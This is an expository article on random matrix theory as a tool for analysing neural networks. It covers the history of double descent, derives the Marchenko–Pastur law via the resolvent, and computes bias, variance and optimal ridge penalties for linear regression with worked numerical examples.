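# Random matrix theory as a tool for understanding neural networks and double descent

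## Why random matrices are used to study neural networks

Random matrix theory is the branch of probability that studies very large matrices with random entries, especially their eigenvalues, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors along certain directions. *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (Liao and Mahoney, 2025) traces the theory to the statistician John Wishart and the physicist Eugene Wigner, and describes its long use in physics, statistics, finance and wireless communication. Neural networks consist largely of big matrices, and their training data form another, so since about 2017 researchers have used the theory to calculate how well simplified networks predict new data. Their formulas reproduce double descent, a pattern that contradicts a standard textbook rule. As a model grows, its error on new data can fall, rise to a sharp peak, and then fall again.

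### Networks, training error and test error

A neural network turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into a prediction by passing it through layers. A layer multiplies an input vector x with d entries by a matrix W of adjustable numbers, called weights, and applies a fixed activation function f to each entry of the result, giving f(Wx). A common choice of f, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If f were linear, any stack of layers would be equivalent to multiplication by a single matrix. If W has N rows, the layer produces N numbers, called features, and N is the layer's width. A two-layer network predicts by summing these features with a second set of weights, and a deep network feeds them into further layers.

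Training starts from random weights. Gradient descent then changes them in small steps, each reducing the error on n training samples with correct answers, or labels. The training error is the average squared difference between predictions and labels on those samples. The test error, which is what matters in use, is the same average on new data from the same source. The two can differ widely because a flexible model can fit the random noise in its training labels along with the real pattern.

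The simplest model with this problem is linear regression, which predicts a label as a weighted sum of p inputs with coefficients β. Least squares chooses β to minimize the training error. Ridge regression adds a penalty and minimizes (1/n)‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖², where y lists the labels, X is the matrix of inputs with one row per sample, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. As λ shrinks to zero (the "ridgeless" limit), ridge regression becomes ordinary least squares. If many coefficient vectors minimize the training error, the limit is the shortest one.

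Statisticians split the expected test error into the sum of the squared bias, the variance, and the noise variance σ² of the labels, which no model can remove. Bias and variance describe the predictions we would get by refitting the model on many fresh draws of the n samples. The bias is the gap between the average of those predictions and the truth, and the variance is how much the predictions scatter around their average.

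### The double-descent curve

Splitting a model's error into bias and variance leads to a familiar argument about model size. A small model has high bias because it cannot express the real pattern, and a large one has high variance because it fits noise, so test error plotted against size should look like a U. According to *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2018), a 1992 study showed this trade-off convincingly for nearest-neighbor and kernel methods, and also reported that a neural network's variance rises with its width. One textbook concluded that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". Yet practitioners routinely train very large neural networks to zero training error, and these networks predict well.

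Belkin, Hsu and colleagues put both observations on one curve, which they named "double descent", in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018, final version 2019). They trained random-features models on n = 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A random-features model is a two-layer network whose first-layer weights stay random while training adjusts only the output weights. As they increased the number of features N, test error first followed the usual U, then peaked at N = n, the interpolation threshold, where the model could first fit the training data exactly. At that size the model was useless as a classifier. With more features, the error fell below the bottom of the U, and it was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features.

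A similar curve appeared when they trained every weight of a two-layer network on 4,000 images. The threshold was about 40,000 parameters (roughly 50 hidden units), because the network had to fit ten outputs per image, one for each digit.

Every model past the threshold has zero training error, so training error can't explain the second descent. Belkin and colleagues attribute it to the length of the coefficient vector. With more features than samples, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data, and their procedure takes the shortest. Adding features widens the choice, so the shortest vector gets shorter and the fitted function smoother. In a toy problem with ten data points, going from 40 to 4,000 random features cut the rescaled length from about 695 to about 159. Their theorem supports this explanation for noiseless data. For real data, the explanation depends on experiments and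 on the assumption that smooth functions suit the problem.

Belkin and colleagues also suggested that the peak had gone unnoticed because statisticians nearly always regularize, with a ridge penalty for instance, which flattens it. In *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) disagreed that it had gone unnoticed. Vallet and co-authors had shown the effect experimentally in 1989, for linear classifiers and with sample size on the horizontal axis. Opper and co-authors had derived it theoretically in 1990, and in 2000 Duin had published curves for real data much like those of Belkin and colleagues. Loog and colleagues conceded that the demonstration for neural networks and random forests was new.

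Two more recent precursors studied neural networks directly. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, applied random matrix theory to linear networks. They found that overfitting during long training is worst when the number of parameters equals the number of samples, and that a smaller or larger model can avoid it. Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, saw the same fall, cusp and second fall in the test error of deep networks, and found that the cusp disappears if training stops early. They also showed that the threshold of a trained network depends on the structure of the data, so it need not occur where parameters equal samples. For ReLU networks with a single output, their argument gives only an upper bound of four parameters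 per sample.

### Where the random matrices are

The n training samples, stacked as rows, form the data matrix X, with n rows and d columns. If the samples are random draws from some source, X is a random matrix. The weight matrix W is random because training starts from random numbers. Passing all the samples through the first layer gives the feature matrix F = f(XWᵀ/√d), with n rows and N columns, which is random because X and W are. Pedregosa, Paquette and colleagues point out in *Random Matrix Theory for Machine Learning* that fitting a random-features model is ridge regression with F in place of X. F is much harder to analyze than X because the nonlinearity makes its entries depend on one another in a complicated way.

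The eigenvalues of these matrices control the test error. A small example has four samples with two inputs each: (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each input averages zero, so the covariance matrix is C = XᵀX/n. Its entries are the average products of the inputs, and its rows are (5, 4) and (4, 5). The 5s are the variances of the inputs, and the 4s show that the two inputs tend to rise and fall together.

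An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor. C sends (1, 1) to (9, 9) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 9 and 1. The data have nine times as much variance along the first direction as along the second. Singular values extend the idea to non-square matrices. The singular values of A are the square roots of the eigenvalues of AᵀA, so those of X/√n are 3 and 1.

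If the labels have noise of variance σ² and we fit them by least squares, the estimated coefficient along an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue s has variance σ²/(ns). This is σ²/36 along (1, 1) and σ²/4 along (1, −1). If the last two samples were (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1) instead, the smaller eigenvalue would drop to 0.01 and the variance in that direction would rise to 25σ², because the fit amplifies noise in directions where the data barely vary. Ridge regression changes the variance to σ²s/(n(s + λ)²), which is 0.25σ² in this direction for λ = 0.09, but it also adds bias by shrinking the average estimate to a tenth of the true coefficient.

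The peak at the interpolation threshold is this same effect in many directions at once. Advani and Saxe showed that when the numbers of samples and parameters are about equal, the covariance matrix of random data has many eigenvalues that are tiny but not zero. With more samples than parameters, all the eigenvalues are well above zero, and with fewer, some are exactly zero and the rest are well above it. An eigenvalue of exactly zero does not amplify noise, because the data carry no information in that direction and gradient descent never moves the coefficient from its starting value. This reduces accuracy by an amount that does not grow with training.

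### The proportional limit

Exact formulas for finite matrices are rarely available, so theorists let the sizes go to infinity, where random fluctuations average out and quantities such as the test error converge to fixed values. The result depends on which sizes grow. Classical statistics holds the number of parameters p fixed and lets the number of samples n grow, so p/n goes to zero. Much work on kernel methods and random features instead takes p/n to infinity. Neither limit can show the double descent peak in test error, because the peak occurs at a finite, nonzero ratio, which is p/n = 1 in linear regression.

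If 100 independent inputs each have variance 1, every eigenvalue of their true covariance matrix is 1. With a million samples, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix all lie within about 2 percent of 1. With 125 samples, they spread from roughly 0.01 to 3.6, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law, the formula for the spectrum of such matrices. Someone reasoning from the first case would not expect the small eigenvalues that cause large errors in the second.

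Random matrix theory is often applied to neural networks in the proportional limit, in which the numbers of samples, input dimensions and features all grow to infinity while their ratios stay fixed. In *Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning*, Pennington and Worah justify this limit by noting that successful networks tend to have many parameters and be trained on many samples, with the two numbers often of roughly the same order of magnitude. The limit is also the natural setting of random matrix theory. Theorists can vary the ratio of features to samples, p/n, through 1 and study how the error rises and falls.

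### Very wide networks as linear models

Linear regression and random-features models are linear in the parameters that training adjusts, and a neural network with all its weights in training is not. The case for studying the linear models anyway rests largely on what happens at great width. Write h(x; θ) for a network's output on input x when its parameters are θ, and θ₀ for the random starting values. For small changes in the parameters,

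h(x; θ) ≈ h(x; θ₀) + ∇h(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where ∇h is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to each parameter. The right-hand side can depend on x in a complicated way, but it is linear in θ − θ₀. Training it is therefore linear regression, with the derivatives at initialization as the input features. As Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, explain, these features are random because θ₀ is, and under this approximation gradient descent ends at the shortest parameter change that fits the data.

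Small weight changes can be enough because a wide network has so many weights. Consider a two-layer network that sums N hidden units and divides by √N. Each unit's weights need to move only by about 1/√N to change the output by an amount of order 1, provided the changes all push the output in the same direction. Summing N changes of size 1/√N gives √N, and dividing by √N gives 1. The error of the linear approximation depends on the squares of the weight changes, so it is about N × (1/N) / √N = 1/√N, which vanishes as the network widens.

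Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved a version of this for networks of any depth. The neural tangent kernel is the function K(x, x′) = ∇h(x; θ) · ∇h(x′; θ), which measures how much a training step on x′ changes the prediction at x. It generally changes as θ changes, but at infinite width it becomes non-random and stays constant throughout training. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, worked out what this implies for the weights and checked it at finite width. They trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for about 131,000 steps. The relative change in the weights shrank in proportion to 1/√width in the first and last layers and 1/width in the middle layers. The predictions of the original and linearized networks agreed closely even at practical sizes.

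It is still an assumption that a given real network behaves this way. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, traced the effect to a choice of scaling. Almost any model will train in this "lazy" way if its output starts near zero and is then multiplied by a large constant. If the sum over hidden units is divided by N instead of √N, each weight has to move by an amount of order 1, and the linear approximation no longer holds, however wide the network is. When they pushed standard image-recognition networks into the lazy regime, the networks performed worse than before and no better than some classical linear methods. The lecture notes *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) also describe linearized networks as significantly less powerful than fully trained ones. This is consistent with the agreement that Lee and colleagues measured,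 because a network can follow its linear approximation closely and still learn less than it would have under another scaling. The random-features model does not require the assumption, because its first layer is frozen and the model is exactly linear in the weights that training adjusts.

### Pennington and Pastur

Jeffrey Pennington, a researcher at Google, began publishing random matrix calculations for neural networks with several co-authors in 2017. In a Stanford lecture that November, *Understanding and Improving Deep Learning with Random Matrix Theory*, Pennington (2017) argued that an exact theory of deep learning would probably be either intractable or uninformative, and that large complex systems can often be understood through random models, as in statistical physics. He added that random models suit neural networks in particular because their weights start out random, and training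 may add only a low-rank change, one confined to a few directions. His papers that year studied the spectrum of a layer's features, the curvature of the training error as a function of the weights, and how signals stretch and shrink as they pass through a deep network.

Leonid Pastur, a mathematician in Kharkiv, came to neural networks from random matrix theory. He and Vladimir Marchenko published the Marchenko–Pastur law in 1967, long before anyone applied it to machine learning. Pastur (2020), *On Random Matrices Arising in Deep Neural Networks*, examined a formula that Pennington, Samuel Schoenholz and Surya Ganguli had derived for deep random networks. Their derivation treated certain matrices as independent of the weights, although those matrices are computed from the weights, and no existing theorem covered that dependence. Pastur supplied the missing argument for Gaussian weights and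 confirmed the formula.

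## The resolvent and the Marchenko–Pastur law

The peak in test error at the interpolation threshold comes from small eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, so a theory of the peak has to predict those eigenvalues. Calculating them individually is impractical for random data because each one depends on every entry of the matrix. Random matrix theory instead uses the resolvent, a matrix that contains the same information and is easier to handle algebraically.

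### The resolvent and its trace

For a symmetric p × p matrix M and a number z that is not one of its eigenvalues, the resolvent is

Q(z) = (M − zI)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. Q(z) has the same eigenvectors as M, and each eigenvalue s of M becomes 1/(s − z). Ridge regression already contains a resolvent. With M = XᵀX/n and z = −λ, the resolvent is (XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹, and multiplying it by Xᵀy/n gives the ridge coefficients.

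The Stieltjes transform m(z) is the average of the resolvent's eigenvalues, which is its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by p:

m(z) = (1/p) tr Q(z) = (1/p) Σ 1/(sᵢ − z).

The 2 × 2 covariance matrix from the earlier example, with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), has eigenvalues 9 and 1. Its resolvent at z = −1 has rows (0.3, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.3), so m(−1) = 0.3, the average of 1/10 and 1/2. The diagonal matrix with entries 9 and 1 has the same eigenvalues, and hence the same m(z) for every z, but its resolvent at −1 has 0.1 and 0.5 on the diagonal. The two matrices differ only in their eigenvectors. Liao and Mahoney call the resolvent the more basic object because taking the trace discards the eigenvectors.

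### Reading the spectrum from m(z)

To recover the eigenvalues from m(z), let z = x + iη, a point just above the real axis. Each eigenvalue s then adds η/((s − x)² + η²), divided by p, to the imaginary part of m(z). As a function of x, this is a bump centred on s, with a width of about η and an area of π/p however small η is. So Im m(x + iη)/π is a smoothed histogram of the eigenvalues. For the 2 × 2 example with η = 0.1, it is about 1.59 at x = 9 and about 0.002 at x = 5, which has no eigenvalue nearby.

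Fleermann and Kirsch (2022), in *Proof Methods in Random Matrix Theory*, point out that this is a kernel density estimate, a standard statistical way of turning a list of observations into a smooth curve, with η as the smoothing width. For a finite matrix, a very small η produces a separate spike at every eigenvalue. In the limit of infinitely large matrices the spikes merge, and the density of the spectrum at x is

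ρ(x) = (1/π) lim Im m(x + iη) as η → 0.

We use complex z because, for real z, 1/(s − z) can be arbitrarily large when z is close to an eigenvalue s. When z has imaginary part η > 0, no term is larger than 1/η in absolute value, and the proofs below depend on that bound.

Sign conventions differ between papers. Some define the resolvent as (zI − M)⁻¹, which also flips the sign of the trace. Pastur and Slavin, who extend Pastur's proof for deep networks to non-Gaussian weights, note that their f(z), which matches m(z) here, is minus the G(z) of Pennington and his co-authors. With G, the density is −Im G/π. The sign of the derivative also depends on the variable. At z = −λ, the derivative of m is positive with respect to z and negative with respect to λ. In Liao and Mahoney's overview, the formulas for the error of ridge regression need the derivative with respect to the penalty λ, but the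 expression printed for m′ is the derivative with respect to z.

### Deriving the law

Suppose the entries of the n × p data matrix X are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The true covariance matrix is I, so all its eigenvalues are 1. The off-diagonal entries of the sample covariance matrix M = XᵀX/n are small, typically of size 1/√n, but each row has p − 1 of them, and their squares add up to about p/n. If p and n grow together with p/n fixed at γ, this sum does not shrink, and neither does the spread of M's eigenvalues around 1.

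Fleermann and Kirsch find the limiting spectrum by removing one input at a time. (They store samples as columns, so their X is the transpose of the one here. Liao and Mahoney do the same.) Let c be column j of X, which lists the n sampled values of input j. Let X₋ be the matrix of the other columns, and M₋ = X₋ᵀX₋/n. The standard formula for inverting a matrix in blocks gives the j-th diagonal entry of the resolvent:

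Qⱼⱼ = 1 / (cᵀc/n − z − cᵀBc/n), with B = X₋(M₋ − zI)⁻¹X₋ᵀ/n.

This is exact. The approximation comes from the quadratic form cᵀBc, which is the sum of Bᵢₖcᵢcₖ over all i and k. B does not involve column j, so c and B are independent. The terms with i ≠ k therefore average to zero and the terms with i = k average to Bᵢᵢ, which gives the whole sum an average of tr B. The sum typically deviates from tr B by a constant times the square root of the sum of the squared entries of B. This deviation grows only like √n, so after division by n it vanishes as n grows. Probabilists call this concentration of quadratic forms. In the simplest case, B is the identity and cᵀc/n is close to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 for 2,000 Gaussian samples.

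It remains to find tr B/n. Reordering the product inside the trace gives

tr B/n = (1/n) tr[(M₋ − zI)⁻¹M₋] = (1/n)[(p − 1) + z tr(M₋ − zI)⁻¹],

where the second step writes M₋ as (M₋ − zI) + zI. Removing one column out of p changes the trace of the resolvent by a bounded amount, which is negligible next to n. So tr B/n tends to γ + γzm(z), and every diagonal entry of Q tends to the same value, 1/(1 − z − γ − γzm). Since m is the average of the diagonal entries,

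m = 1/(1 − γ − z − γzm).

The unknown m appears on both sides because removing one input leaves a matrix with practically the same spectrum. Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation, γzm² − (1 − γ − z)m + 1 = 0, with the solution

m(z) = [1 − γ − z + √((z − a)(z − b))] / (2γz), where a = (1 − √γ)² and b = (1 + √γ)².

The square root here is the one with non-negative imaginary part. Fleermann and Kirsch rule out the quadratic's other root, which has a minus sign before the square root. If m is an average of 1/(s − z) over non-negative eigenvalues s, the imaginary part of 1 − γ − z − γzm is at most −Im z, and the other root violates this bound.

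For real x between a and b, the product (x − a)(x − b) is negative, so the square root is imaginary and the density is

ρ(x) = √((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πγx), for a ≤ x ≤ b.

The density is zero outside this interval, apart from a possible point mass at x = 0. The matrix X has only n rows, so if p > n, at least p − n eigenvalues of M are exactly zero, which is a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the total.

Fleermann and Kirsch place Marchenko and Pastur's 1967 result at the beginning of random matrix theory, alongside Wigner's semicircle law for symmetric matrices with independent entries. The same method proves Wigner's law, with the simpler equation m = 1/(−z − m).

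Fleermann and Kirsch also prove the Marchenko–Pastur law by the moment method. The average of sᵏ over the eigenvalues equals tr(Mᵏ)/p, and expanding this trace gives a sum over closed walks that alternate between inputs and samples. A walk that uses any link only once averages to zero, because the entries have mean zero. Of the remaining walks, only those that cross every link exactly twice and trace out a tree are numerous enough to matter in the limit. Counting them gives an average of 1 for s, 1 + γ for s², and 1 + 3γ + γ² for s³. The method is concrete and needs no complex numbers, but it requires controlling every moment and then recognizing the distribution that has those moments. The resolvent method reduces the problem to one equation for m(z). It also extends to quantities that depend on eigenvectors, which the moments of the spectrum don't capture, so it is better suited to calculating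 test error.

### The spectrum as γ changes

| γ = p/n | Lower edge | Upper edge | Fraction exactly zero | Average of 1/s over nonzero eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.468 | 1.732 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 2.914 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.0026 | 3.797 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | infinite |
| 1.1 | 0.0024 | 4.198 | 0.09 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.172 | 5.828 | 0.5 | 1 |

With twice as many samples as inputs, the sample eigenvalues range from 0.086 to 2.914 even though every true eigenvalue is 1. *Large-Dimensional Random Matrix Theory and Its Applications in Deep Learning* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2021) plots this case for a simulated matrix with p = 1,000 and n = 2,000, and describes such limiting formulas as very good approximations at finite size. As γ goes to zero, both edges move to 1, so the sample eigenvalues approach the true ones, as in classical statistics.

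The last column of the table measures how strongly inverting M amplifies noise, because the noise variance of a least-squares fit along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s is proportional to 1/s. The average of s is 1 at every γ, so it doesn't show how the amplification changes with γ. The average of 1/s is m(0), and setting z = 0 in the equation for m gives m(0) = 1/(1 − γ) for γ < 1. This is 2 at γ = 0.5 and 100 at γ = 0.99, where the lower edge of the spectrum is about 0.000025.

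At γ = 1 the density grows like 1/(π√x) near zero. About 6 percent of the eigenvalues lie below 0.01, and the average of 1/s diverges. Mathematicians call zero a hard edge because no eigenvalue of M can be negative. *Local Marchenko-Pastur Law at the Hard Edge of Sample Covariance Matrices* (2012) covers square data matrices, and its proofs start from the same formula with one column removed.

Above γ = 1, the nonzero eigenvalues of XᵀX/n are also those of the n × n Gram matrix XXᵀ/n. Applying the law to the Gram matrix, with the roles of inputs and samples swapped, shows that the average of 1/s over the nonzero eigenvalues is 1/(γ − 1). For a fixed number of samples, this average falls as inputs are added, so the Gram matrix becomes easier to invert. Fits that use the shortest coefficient vector involve only these nonzero eigenvalues.

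Two published statements of these edges contain misprints. Pastur and Slavin's equation 1.15 gives the correct density for γ = 1 but prints its support as [1, 4] instead of (0, 4]. Only about 39 percent of the eigenvalues lie above 1. Ge and colleagues state the edges correctly for entries of variance 1, but their formula for a general variance has (1 ± γ)² instead of (1 ± √γ)², which would put the edges at 0.25 and 2.25 when γ = 0.5.

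### Self-averaging and universality

The derivation so far concerns an average over many data sets. The spectrum of a single data set also follows the law, a property physicists call self-averaging. *A short proof of the Marchenko-Pastur theorem* (Yaskov, 2015) uses the fact that adding one sample changes the trace of the resolvent by at most 1/η. Since m(z) is the trace divided by p, one sample can change it by at most 1/(pη). The n samples are independent, so their effects partly cancel and the total fluctuation is at most of order √n/(pη), which goes to zero in the proportional limit. The spectrum of a single matrix therefore converges to the Marchenko–Pastur law with probability 1.

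Single numbers computed from the matrix M, such as m(z), are self-averaging, but M does not converge to its average, I, as the spread of its eigenvalues shows.

The derivation also used only the independence, mean 0, and variance 1 of the entries of X, and the concentration of quadratic forms. A matrix of coin flips (+1 or −1) therefore has the same limiting spectrum as a matrix of Gaussian numbers. This property, called universality, matters for applications because nobody knows the exact distribution of real data.

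Proofs of the law assume different conditions. Fleermann and Kirsch assume bounded moments of every order, which is more than the law needs. Yaskov requires only that, for a sample x with p entries, (xᵀAx − tr A)/p tends to zero for every sequence of matrices A of bounded norm. For independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1, this is equivalent to the Lindeberg condition, a mild requirement that, roughly, rare huge values contribute a negligible share of the variance. The condition always holds when all entries share one distribution with finite variance.

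Yaskov's condition also allows entries within a sample to depend on one another, as neighbouring pixels do, as long as the quadratic forms concentrate. *Marchenko-Pastur law with relaxed independence conditions* (2019) establishes this for samples built from independent blocks of dependent entries, and for a random tensor model. Concentration is sufficient for the law but not necessary in general. In *The necessary and sufficient conditions in the Marchenko-Pastur theorem*, Yaskov (2015) showed that it becomes necessary if the law must also hold after every projection of the data onto fewer orthogonal directions.

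Multiplying each Gaussian sample by its own random factor, either 0.5 or 1.32 with equal probability, breaks the condition. The entries are still uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, but xᵀx/p is now close to 0.25 or 1.75 instead of 1, and the variance of the eigenvalues is about 1.56γ instead of γ. Images that differ in overall contrast plausibly have some of this structure.

Universality in this sense applies to the bulk of the spectrum, meaning the limiting fraction of eigenvalues in each interval. A few eigenvalues can lie far outside the bulk without changing these fractions, and such outliers are important in trained networks.

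### Deterministic equivalents

Test error depends on eigenvectors as well as eigenvalues. A fit recovers the true coefficients more easily when they point along a direction in which the data vary a lot, so two problems with identical spectra can have very different errors. Calculating the error therefore requires quantities such as aᵀQ(z)a for a particular vector a, which m(z) alone does not determine.

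A deterministic equivalent of the resolvent Q(z) is a non-random matrix Q̃(z) such that aᵀQb − aᵀQ̃b and (1/n) tr(AQ) − (1/n) tr(AQ̃) both go to zero for any fixed vectors a and b and matrix A of bounded size. Liao and Mahoney build their overview around this idea. They show that any average of a smooth function over chosen eigenvalues, weighted by how a and b project on the eigenvectors, is an integral of aᵀQ(z)b around a loop in the complex plane, so all such averages follow once Q̃ is known.

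Their main result for linear models allows correlated inputs. Let the true covariance matrix be Σ, with bounded eigenvalues, and let X = ZΣ^(1/2), where Z has independent entries with mean 0, variance 1 and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Then

Q̃(z) = (Σ/(1 + δ) − zI)⁻¹, where δ = (1/n) tr(ΣQ̃(z)).

The derivation removes one sample x instead of one input. The Sherman–Morrison formula for updating an inverse gives Qx = Q₋x/(1 + xᵀQ₋x/n), where Q₋ is the resolvent without that sample. The quadratic form in the denominator concentrates around δ. Because Q already includes x, the sample's contribution to the product is multiplied by about 1/(1 + δ). When Σ = I, δ equals γm(z), Q̃ is m(z)I, and the equation for δ reduces to the Marchenko–Pastur equation. All directions are alike in this case, so the spectrum is enough without information about the eigenvectors.

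Setting z = −λ and rearranging gives

Q̃(−λ) = (1 + δ)(Σ + λ(1 + δ)I)⁻¹.

Up to an overall factor, this is what ridge regression would use with the true covariance and a larger penalty, λ(1 + δ). Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, take this as the central fact about high-dimensional regression. They treat the randomness of a finite sample as noise that multiplies the true covariance and, on average, rescales the penalty.

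For example, suppose half of the inputs have variance 4 and half have variance 0.25, with γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1. Solving the equation gives δ ≈ 0.64, so the effective penalty is about 0.164. For a vector a of length 1, aᵀQa is about 0.39 if a lies along a high-variance input and about 3.96 if it lies along a low-variance one. The Stieltjes transform is the average of the two, 2.18, which is far from both values.

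The product of two deterministic equivalents is not generally a deterministic equivalent for the product. Squared errors contain Q², for example, and squaring Q̃ gives the wrong answer because the fluctuations that cancel in Q do not cancel in its square. At γ = 0.5 with Σ = I and no penalty, the average of 1/s is 2, but the average of 1/s² is 8, not 4. Since the derivative of Q(z) with respect to z is exactly Q(z)², differentiating Q̃(z) gives a correct deterministic equivalent for Q².

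## From the resolvent to the learning curve of linear regression

For linear regression, the deterministic equivalents of Q and Q² are nearly all it takes to compute the whole double-descent curve.

Suppose the labels are a weighted sum of the p inputs plus noise, y = Xβ + ε, where the entries of ε are independent with mean 0 and variance σ². Let Σ and M be the true and sample covariance matrices, as before, and let Q = (M + λI)⁻¹. The ridge estimate is β̂ = QXᵀy/n. On a new input x₀, the prediction differs from the noiseless answer x₀ᵀβ by x₀ᵀ(β̂ − β). The average square of this difference over new inputs is the excess test error, (β̂ − β)ᵀΣ(β̂ − β), and the full test error is larger by σ².

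### Bias and variance

Substituting y = Xβ + ε gives β̂ = QMβ + QXᵀε/n. Since Q(M + λI) = I, the product QM equals I − λQ, so

β̂ − β = −λQβ + QXᵀε/n.

The λQβ term is the shrinkage that the penalty causes, and the other term is noise that leaks into the coefficients. Averaging the squared error over the noise removes the cross terms and leaves

excess test error = λ²βᵀQΣQβ + (σ²/n) tr(ΣMQ²),

which is the squared bias plus the variance.

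Now let the features be uncorrelated with variance 1, so that Σ = I. The bias becomes λ²βᵀQ²β. The deterministic equivalent of Q(z) is m(z)I in this case, so Q² has the equivalent m′(z)I. Writing r² for ‖β‖², the bias converges to

r²λ²m′(−λ).

It depends on β only through its length, because no direction differs from any other.

The trace in the variance is the sum of s/(s + λ)² over the eigenvalues s of M. Each term splits as

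s/(s + λ)² = 1/(s + λ) − λ/(s + λ)².

Averaged over the eigenvalues, the right-hand side is m(−λ) − λm′(−λ). There are p eigenvalues and the prefactor is σ²/n, so with γ = p/n the variance converges to

σ²γ[m(−λ) − λm′(−λ)].

The Marchenko–Pastur equation supplies m explicitly:

m(−λ) = [√((1 − γ + λ)² + 4γλ) − (1 − γ + λ)] / (2γλ).

### The curve without a penalty

Below the threshold (γ < 1), every eigenvalue of M stays away from zero, so m and m′ remain finite as λ → 0. The bias vanishes, and since m(0) = 1/(1 − γ), the variance tends to σ²γ/(1 − γ).

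Above the threshold, a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues are exactly zero. Each of them contributes 1/λ to the average that defines m and 1/λ² to the one that defines m′. Over the remaining fraction 1/γ, the average of 1/s is 1/(γ − 1). For small λ, therefore,

m(−λ) ≈ (1 − 1/γ)/λ + 1/(γ(γ − 1)) and m′(−λ) ≈ (1 − 1/γ)/λ² + a constant.

Multiplying m′ by r²λ² gives a bias of r²(1 − 1/γ). In the variance the terms in 1/λ cancel, which leaves σ²/(γ − 1). The excess test error of ridgeless regression is therefore

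- σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1,
- r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

Hastie and colleagues explain the bias geometrically. The shortest solution lies in the n-dimensional subspace that the samples span. Projecting a fixed p-dimensional vector onto a random subspace of that dimension keeps, on average, a fraction n/p = 1/γ of its squared length, and the bias comes from the part that is lost.

The table gives the excess error for r² = 5 and σ² = 1. Its last two columns anticipate the best ridge penalty.

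| γ = p/n | Smallest nonzero eigenvalue | Bias | Variance | Excess error, no penalty | Best λ | Excess error, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.0026 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0.18 | 1.59 |
| 1.1 | 0.0024 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 | 0.22 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 0.172 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 3.11 |
| 10 | 4.68 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 2 | 4.59 |

The peak comes entirely from the variance, which is σ²/n times the sum of 1/s over the nonzero eigenvalues. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue goes to zero as γ approaches 1 from either side. Atanasov and colleagues call this the key effect behind double descent in linear regression.

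A model that always predicts zero has an excess error of r², which is 5 here. Hastie and colleagues show that, below the threshold, least squares has a lower error than this only when γ < r²/(r² + σ²), here 0.83. Above the threshold, the shortest solution has a lower error only when r² > σ² and γ > r²/(r² − σ²), here 1.25. The second descent reaches its minimum of 3.47 near γ = 1.81, and then the error climbs back towards 5 as the bias comes to dominate. The error is lowest overall as γ → 0. If r² ≤ σ², the error above the threshold falls steadily but never gets below r².

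The squared length of the estimate follows the same pattern. Hastie and colleagues find that above the threshold it converges to r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1). With these numbers it is 14.5 at γ = 1.1, 3.5 at γ = 2 and 0.61 at γ = 10, while the squared length of the true coefficient vector is 5. This agrees with Belkin and colleagues' observation that the fitted coefficients get shorter as features are added, but by γ = 10 the estimate is far too short.

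### The best penalty removes the peak

In terms of the eigenvalues of M, the excess error for uncorrelated features is the average of

(r²λ² + σ²γs)/(s + λ)².

The derivative of this expression with respect to λ is 2s(r²λ − σ²γ)/(s + λ)³. For every positive s it is negative when λ < γσ²/r² and positive when λ is larger. A single penalty is therefore best for all the eigenvalues at once:

λ* = γσ²/r².

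At λ* the numerator equals σ²γ(s + λ*), so each term reduces to σ²γ/(s + λ*), and the average is σ²γm(−λ*). The average stays finite at γ = 1, where it is 1.79 in the example. Even with a much smaller penalty, λ = 0.001, the excess error at γ = 1 is about 15, while at λ = 0 it is infinite.

In the last column of the table, the error rises smoothly with γ, without a peak or a second descent. Far above the threshold, even the best penalty barely reduces the error, because the variance is already small and no penalty can recover the part of β that the samples do not determine.

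*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that with Gaussian features and the best penalty λ*, more data never increases the expected error, at any finite n and p. At λ*, the formula for n samples is the expected sum of σ²/(t + pσ²/r²) over the eigenvalues t of XᵀX. A new sample x adds xxᵀ to XᵀX, which cannot lower any eigenvalue, so no term in the sum can grow. The paper also proves the result for any penalty above λ*.

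Without a penalty, more data can greatly increase the error. With p fixed at 200 features and the same r² and σ², the excess error is 3.5 with 100 samples, more than 10 with 182, and 1 with 400. With the best penalty, these errors become 3.11, 1.98 and 0.74.

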